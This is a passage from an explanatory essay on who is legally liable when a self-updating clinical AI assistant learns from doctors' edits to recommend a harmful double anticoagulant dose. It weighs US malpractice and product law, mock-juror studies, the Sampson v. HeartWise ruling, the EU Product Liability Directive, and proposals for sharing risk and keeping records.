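| Doctors who made the edits | Yes, as a group | No | Hardly | No |
| Doctor who accepted the dose | Yes | Some | Yes, for accepting it | Yes |
| Hospital | Yes | If it took updates unchecked or overworked its staff | Yes, to the patient | Yes |
| Manufacturer | Yes | Yes, for weak testing | Yes, for the update | Yes |
| Foundation-model supplier | Yes, by supplying the model | Probably not | Only about its own model | Probably not |

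The assistant learned its error from the doctors' edits, but each edit was right for the patient concerned, and no single edit made a difference. The doctors also couldn't have foreseen what the assistant would learn. Someone who did nothing wrong can still have a duty to explain their part in an error. The treating doctor can explain why they accepted the suggestion, but only the manufacturer can find out why the assistant made it. Compensation can also be due without blame, since under strict product liability a company pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful.

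The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't fully predict what they will do, so it would be unfair to blame anyone for it. The argument has some force about blame. If the manufacturer had tested the update on thousands of kidney patients and still missed the error, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. But the manufacturer would still owe the patient an explanation, and the law could still make it pay. There is hardly a gap in the case described here, since a better test or a limit on the daily total would have prevented the injury.

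### The claim against the doctor

To win a malpractice claim in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed her a duty, breached it and thereby injured her (Tacconelli, Merane et al., *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The doctor clearly owed her a duty, and whether the doctor breached it depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances.

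The doctor can argue that the assistant had handled kidney patients correctly for months, and that nobody had told the doctor it no longer did so. This is a better defence than tiredness, which is weak because reading the guideline would have taken seconds.

Causation can be hard to prove because enoxaparin sometimes causes bleeding even at the right dose. Suppose 2% of such patients have a serious bleed on one injection a day and 5% on two. The error then accounts for three in five bleeds on the higher dose, or 60%, which meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If the higher dose raised the risk only to 3%, the error would account for one bleed in three, and the patient could lose against every defendant.

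#### Experiments with mock jurors

American juries decide whether a doctor was careful enough, after hearing experts hired by each side. Some legal scholars feared that doctors would reject useful AI advice if it departed from standard care, since following it could expose them to lawsuits. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* by asking 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient.

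Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a cancer patient. In each, an AI system recommended a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

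| AI's advice and doctor's decision | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups rated doctors higher for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it, but gave similar ratings for accepting and rejecting non-standard advice. American participants rated doctors who chose the standard dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when the AI had advised against it, and the same was true of the non-standard dose.

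The enoxaparin doctor accepted non-standard advice, so the experiment suggests that the assistant's support would help the doctor a little with an American jury. It might help less than in the experiment's story, where a non-standard dose could be seen as personalised treatment, because the enoxaparin suggestion contradicts the guideline. The participants also answered alone and online, with no lawyers' arguments or discussion among jurors, and rated reasonableness instead of reaching a verdict.

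*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran simulated trials of radiologists who had missed a problem that AI had flagged. Of the mock jurors, 72.9% sided with the patient when the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and 78.7% did when the radiologist had missed a lung cancer. Both figures were higher than when the AI had missed the problem too. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after learning how often the AI made errors. A radiologist would struggle to use that defence if the version of the AI was four hours old, because nobody would yet know its error rate in practice.

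If doctors expect to lose in court after overruling the software, they have a reason to accept doubtful suggestions. An assistant that learns from which suggestions doctors accept would then treat those accepted out of legal caution as correct.

#### Why clinicians attract the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator tends to take the blame when an automated system fails. Researchers at Johns Hopkins made a similar point about medicine in 2025, writing that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. According to Bettelheim, the researchers noted that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

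A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* predicted that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault". Other doctors in the study were unsure whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable.

In the enoxaparin case, the doctor could have stopped the wrong dose but had no control over the update, the test or the missing limit on the total daily dose. A court that looks only at the last decision before the injury will miss the earlier decisions that made the error likely.

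### The claim against the hospital

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable for their negligence. The patient can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent, for instance because it allowed updates to the assistant without a trial or notice to staff, or because it scheduled shifts too long for careful checking.

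Health care providers already carry most of the liability risk. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, said at a conference that in most states providers are "the liable party" when something goes wrong with an AI tool. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Anderson sees a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and answer for them.

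The hospital's best reply is that it couldn't have found the error. It treats few patients with kidney failure on any one night, while the manufacturer had data from 200 hospitals. But the hospital chose to accept updates automatically, and it could have asked for the test results or waited until other sites had tried the new version.

### The claim against the manufacturer

The patient could sue the manufacturer for negligence or for selling a defective product. American law recognises three kinds of defect: in manufacture, design and warnings. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and if it doesn't, the patient has to prove negligence. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, sees a trend towards holding companies responsible for what their AI systems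 do.

FDA clearance through the 510(k) route usually doesn't block such a lawsuit. The Supreme Court has given much stronger protection to devices that went through premarket approval, the stricter route for the highest-risk products.

A manufacturing defect claim fits poorly, because every hospital received exactly the version the company meant to release. The design claim is stronger. In many states the patient must show that a safer design was practical, and a limit on the daily total would have been cheap and easy to add. The warning claim also looks strong. Makers of medical products usually have a duty to warn the doctor, and nobody had told this doctor to take more care with kidney patients.

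The manufacturer will argue that the doctor made the final decision. That may reduce its share of the damages, but it seldom defeats the claim if the doctor's mistake was foreseeable. The manufacturer's own safety case would be evidence that it was. If the manufacturer assumed in it that doctors catch 80% of wrong doses, it expected them to miss the other 20%.

#### Proving a defect in a version that no longer exists

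The patient's lawyers may not ask for the version of the assistant that made the error until months after the manufacturer replaced it. The medical record may contain only the dose and the doctor's signature. Testing the current version proves little, because it may no longer make the same error.

If the manufacturer kept a working copy of each version, experts could run the patient's data through both many times, because a language model's output can vary between runs. If two injections a day were recommended in 600 of 1,000 runs of the updated version but only 2 of 1,000 runs of its predecessor, that would be strong evidence that the update introduced the error.

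If nobody kept a copy of the version involved, American law offers limited help. A company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a court may penalise it for failing to. But if the company overwrote that version in a routine update the next night, before anyone knew of the injury, the court may have no grounds to penalise it. The federal rules of evidence also generally bar a patient from using a later safety improvement to prove that the product was defective, because allowing this could discourage repairs.

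The patient can still rely on evidence that outlasts the model. The dose-limiting program had the same gap before and after the update, so experts can test that program years later. The company's test plan may show how few kidney patients the tests included. Some states also let a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, though that is difficult for software that gives advice, because a wrong dose can have many causes.

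### The foundation-model supplier

The supplier has a good defence in this case. Its model did not suggest the double dose until the manufacturer retrained it on the edits, and American courts rarely hold the maker of a sound component liable for how another company built it into a product.

The answer would change if the supplier had replaced its model that night without notice and the replacement had caused the error. The manufacturer would probably remain the main target, because it sold a medical product that depended on a model another company could change. The FDA's proposed file on foundation models wouldn't change that because, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the device's sponsor would still have to show that the device was safe and effective.

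### How contracts shift the cost

The patient didn't sign the contracts between these companies, so the contracts generally can't take away her claim, but they can change who pays. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 30% of the fault to the doctor, 20% to the hospital and 50% to the manufacturer. If the hospital has promised to cover the manufacturer's losses (an indemnity), the hospital pays $700,000 and the manufacturer pays nothing.

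Such a clause weakens the incentive to test updates, because it moves the cost from the company that can run better tests to one that can't. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, addressed these clauses in a liability framework in October 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

A manufacturer can face a similar problem with its own supplier. If their contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, say $50,000, the manufacturer may have to pay nearly all the damages from an error the supplier caused. Contracts may also leave all medical decisions to the doctor, which can help a company argue that it had no duty to interpret a result but doesn't make a badly designed product safe.

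### What courts have decided so far

There are few precedents, and no known American judgment concerns an assistant that learned its error from users. The nearest widely cited case is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in May 2023. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for a heart check because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Staff ran a series of tests, and HeartWise's software labelled each result normal or abnormal. His heart ultrasound came back "normal", and according to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition.

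The negligence claim against the developer, HeartWise, failed partly because the family's complaint never alleged that the company had designed its program negligently. The family's experts did not testify that it had, and criticised only the medical care, which was the clinic's job. The court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over how it had described its program. It also sent the negligence claims against the clinic and two doctors back to the lower court, because nobody had properly argued them there. Bettelheim simplifies the judgment in reporting that HeartWise escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

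The decision therefore doesn't establish that developers are protected from liability if a doctor has the final say. It does show that the outcome depends heavily on what the family's lawyers allege. In the enoxaparin case, they should from the start challenge the dose-limiting program and the testing of the update, as well as the doctor's decision. If the manufacturer advertised that its assistant "gets safer every night", that promise could support a separate claim.

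### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive allows an injured person to claim from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.

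If the enoxaparin case happened in Germany with an assistant first sold in 2027, the patient would avoid several legal problems. Software counts as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. The manufacturer therefore can't defend itself by saying that the original version was safe.

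Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control. If the company learns of the double doses at 9 a.m. and leaves the faulty version in place for a week, it is exposed to liability on both grounds.

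Neither the doctor's mistake nor a contract can reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer may try to recover part of the money from the hospital or doctor under national law, but the patient doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

One remaining defence is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive refers to the *objective* state of knowledge, so it isn't enough that the manufacturer itself didn't know. The defence would fail in this case, because an ordinary test with enough kidney patients would have revealed the error. It might have a better chance with an error that appeared only in a rare combination of conditions.

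#### Evidence and presumptions

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
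- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

The second could matter a great deal for learning systems after August 2028, when the AI Act's duty to control feedback loops is due to apply to medical devices. If a manufacturer ignored this duty and a feedback loop led to an injury, courts could presume the product defective.

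If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must also presume whichever of these she shows to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which arguably excludes a version of the model that the company overwrote before the claim. The patient would then have to argue that the deletion made proof excessively difficult. She would still need evidence that a defect was likely, such as similar doses for other patients that night.

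#### Suppliers, hospitals and older products

A supplier whose defective component makes a product unsafe can be liable alongside the manufacturer if the manufacturer authorised or consented to the component. The supplier in the enoxaparin case could argue that the defect came from the manufacturer's design. If the error arose because the supplier replaced the model without telling the manufacturer, the manufacturer might claim that it never consented, although a contract that lets the supplier replace the model at any time looks much like consent.

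A hospital isn't normally liable under the directive. But it can become the manufacturer if it develops a tool for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service. That would give patients some protection against in-house assistants that no notified body has assessed.

Claims against doctors, and most claims against hospitals, therefore depend on national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have given these claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. If the enoxaparin patient sues only the doctor, neither law helps her.

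The new directive's start date creates another gap, because an assistant first sold before 9 December 2026 generally stays under the 1985 rules, which were not written with learning software in mind. The directive's preamble treats a substantial modification, including one made by an update or by continuous learning, as a new release. But under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance are not substantial. An older assistant whose changes were planned and assessed this way could therefore keep updating for years under the 1985 rules.

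### Who should answer?

Current law allows claims against several parties, and each party has proposals for changing the law. Comments to the FDA can influence duties to test, monitor and report, but they can't directly determine who pays an injured patient, which in the United States is mainly a matter of state law.

#### The case for clinicians

Doctors see the patient, can gather facts the assistant lacks and can refuse its advice. If they were never liable, they would have less reason to check it. Patients also need someone who will accept responsibility for a decision and explain it. The AMA itself insists on "meaningful physician oversight" of AI.

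The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, told the FDA that the risk assigned to a product should reflect whether a qualified person reviews its output before it affects care. Treating that review as a safeguard is sensible if it works. But unless a manufacturer has shown that doctors can catch its product's errors, it shouldn't be able to cite their review both to justify lighter testing before sale and to avoid paying damages afterwards.

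The argument for holding doctors responsible is strongest for errors they can see, such as a dose that contradicts the guideline on the screen. It is weak for errors hidden in an update, especially if nobody has told them what changed.

#### The case for developers

Groups representing health care providers argued in comments to the FDA in October 2026 that developers should be responsible because they are best equipped to evaluate their tools, Vaidya reported. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) also argues that developers must be responsible for the "ongoing integrity" of what they sell. According to the letter, hospitals assess the AI they use, but opaque models make flaws hard to find, and small rural hospitals may have no staff for the work.

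The argument for making the manufacturer pay for injuries is particularly strong when a product learns from many hospitals. Only the manufacturer sees all the edits, chooses which to use and can test the result before release. Having to pay would also give it a reason to spend more on testing. Even the device industry accepts part of the argument. In comments quoted by MedTech Dive, a manufacturers' association said that models that update autonomously could call for "specific monitoring mechanisms beyond standard controls".

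However, the hospitals' position has a gap, because their association also asked the FDA not to apply its monitoring standards to decision-support software that is exempt from device law. If an exempt assistant learned an error from edits, hospitals would still expect the vendor to take responsibility, but no FDA standard would require the vendor to look for such errors.

Making developers pay for every error is also risky. They can't prevent a hospital from using a product designed for adults on children, and a company that fears lawsuits over updates may stop releasing good ones. The EU addresses the second problem by also making manufacturers liable for failing to provide safety updates.

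#### The case for sharing or insuring the risk

An AMA issue brief divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health care organisations, giving each distinct duties, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA's general principle is that accountability should rest with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

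In November 2026 it went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability if an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Organisations that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors, and AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data and limitations.

This shield might not protect the doctor in the enoxaparin case. If the assistant's instructions require doctors to check each dose against the guideline, a doctor who accepts a dose without reading it isn't using the assistant as intended. A manufacturer could remove this protection simply by requiring more checks than anyone has time for. A law of this kind would need to take into account whether the expected review was realistic.

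Insurance can pay patients without a long argument about fault. Doctronic, a company that is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has malpractice insurance, and Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability. New Zealand goes further for medical injuries in general, with a public scheme that pays patients without requiring proof of fault.

A learning assistant is hard to insure because one update can injure many people at once. In the enoxaparin example, 200 hospitals receive about 5,500 suggestions a day, roughly 275 of them for patients with kidney failure. If the faulty version doubles the dose in half of those cases and doctors catch 80% of the errors, about 27 patients get the wrong dose in a day. An insurer may therefore demand staged releases and a tested rollback before it agrees to cover the assistant, which would be a useful check.

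Responsibility for an error should depend on what each party could have controlled. The manufacturer should compensate patients for errors that an update introduces, without proof of fault, because it chooses the training data and the tests. It should be able to recover part of the cost from a hospital that misused the product or ignored a clear warning. Doctors should answer for errors they could reasonably have noticed in the time they had. In the enoxaparin case, the manufacturer would then bear most of the cost, but the doctor would still owe the patient an honest account of what happened.

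### Records that make an error traceable

None of these arrangements works well if nobody can establish which version made the suggestion and why. For each suggestion, the manufacturer and hospital between them need to keep:

- the time, the patient's data as the assistant received them, and any retrieved guideline passages or stored notes
- the version of every part that could affect the answer: model, instructions, memory, reference library, thresholds and safety program
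- the exact output and any warnings on the doctor's screen
- what the doctor did with the suggestion, including any edit and the reason given

For each update, the manufacturer also needs to keep:

- a list of the edits and other data used in training, and of those it rejected
- the test plan, the results for each group of patients, and the name of whoever approved the release
- the notices sent to users, and the time each hospital received and withdrew the version
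- a copy of the whole system that experts can still run

As in a clinical trial, the last item needs a contract with the supplier if the foundation model runs on the supplier's computers.

These records must be kept for longer than a version is normally in use. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient has three years to sue after she knows, or should know, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible, with a general cut-off at ten years. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. A company that deletes everything after six months could meet that minimum and still be unable to defend itself or explain to a patient what went wrong.

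Keeping the records for a long time has drawbacks. They contain sensitive health information, so access needs strict limits, and a patient's request to erase data may conflict with the need to preserve evidence. Doctors may also worry that the logs will be used mainly against them. A log showing that the doctor spent four seconds on the suggestion is damaging, but it is weak evidence of fault without information about the doctor's workload that night and the assistant's recent record with similar patients.

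Injury reports also need version details. The American Hospital Association points out that the FDA's reporting system has no categories for problems specific to AI. If each report named the version, investigators could link bleeds that happened at different hospitals on the same night. Otherwise, each hospital may conclude that its own doctor made an isolated mistake.
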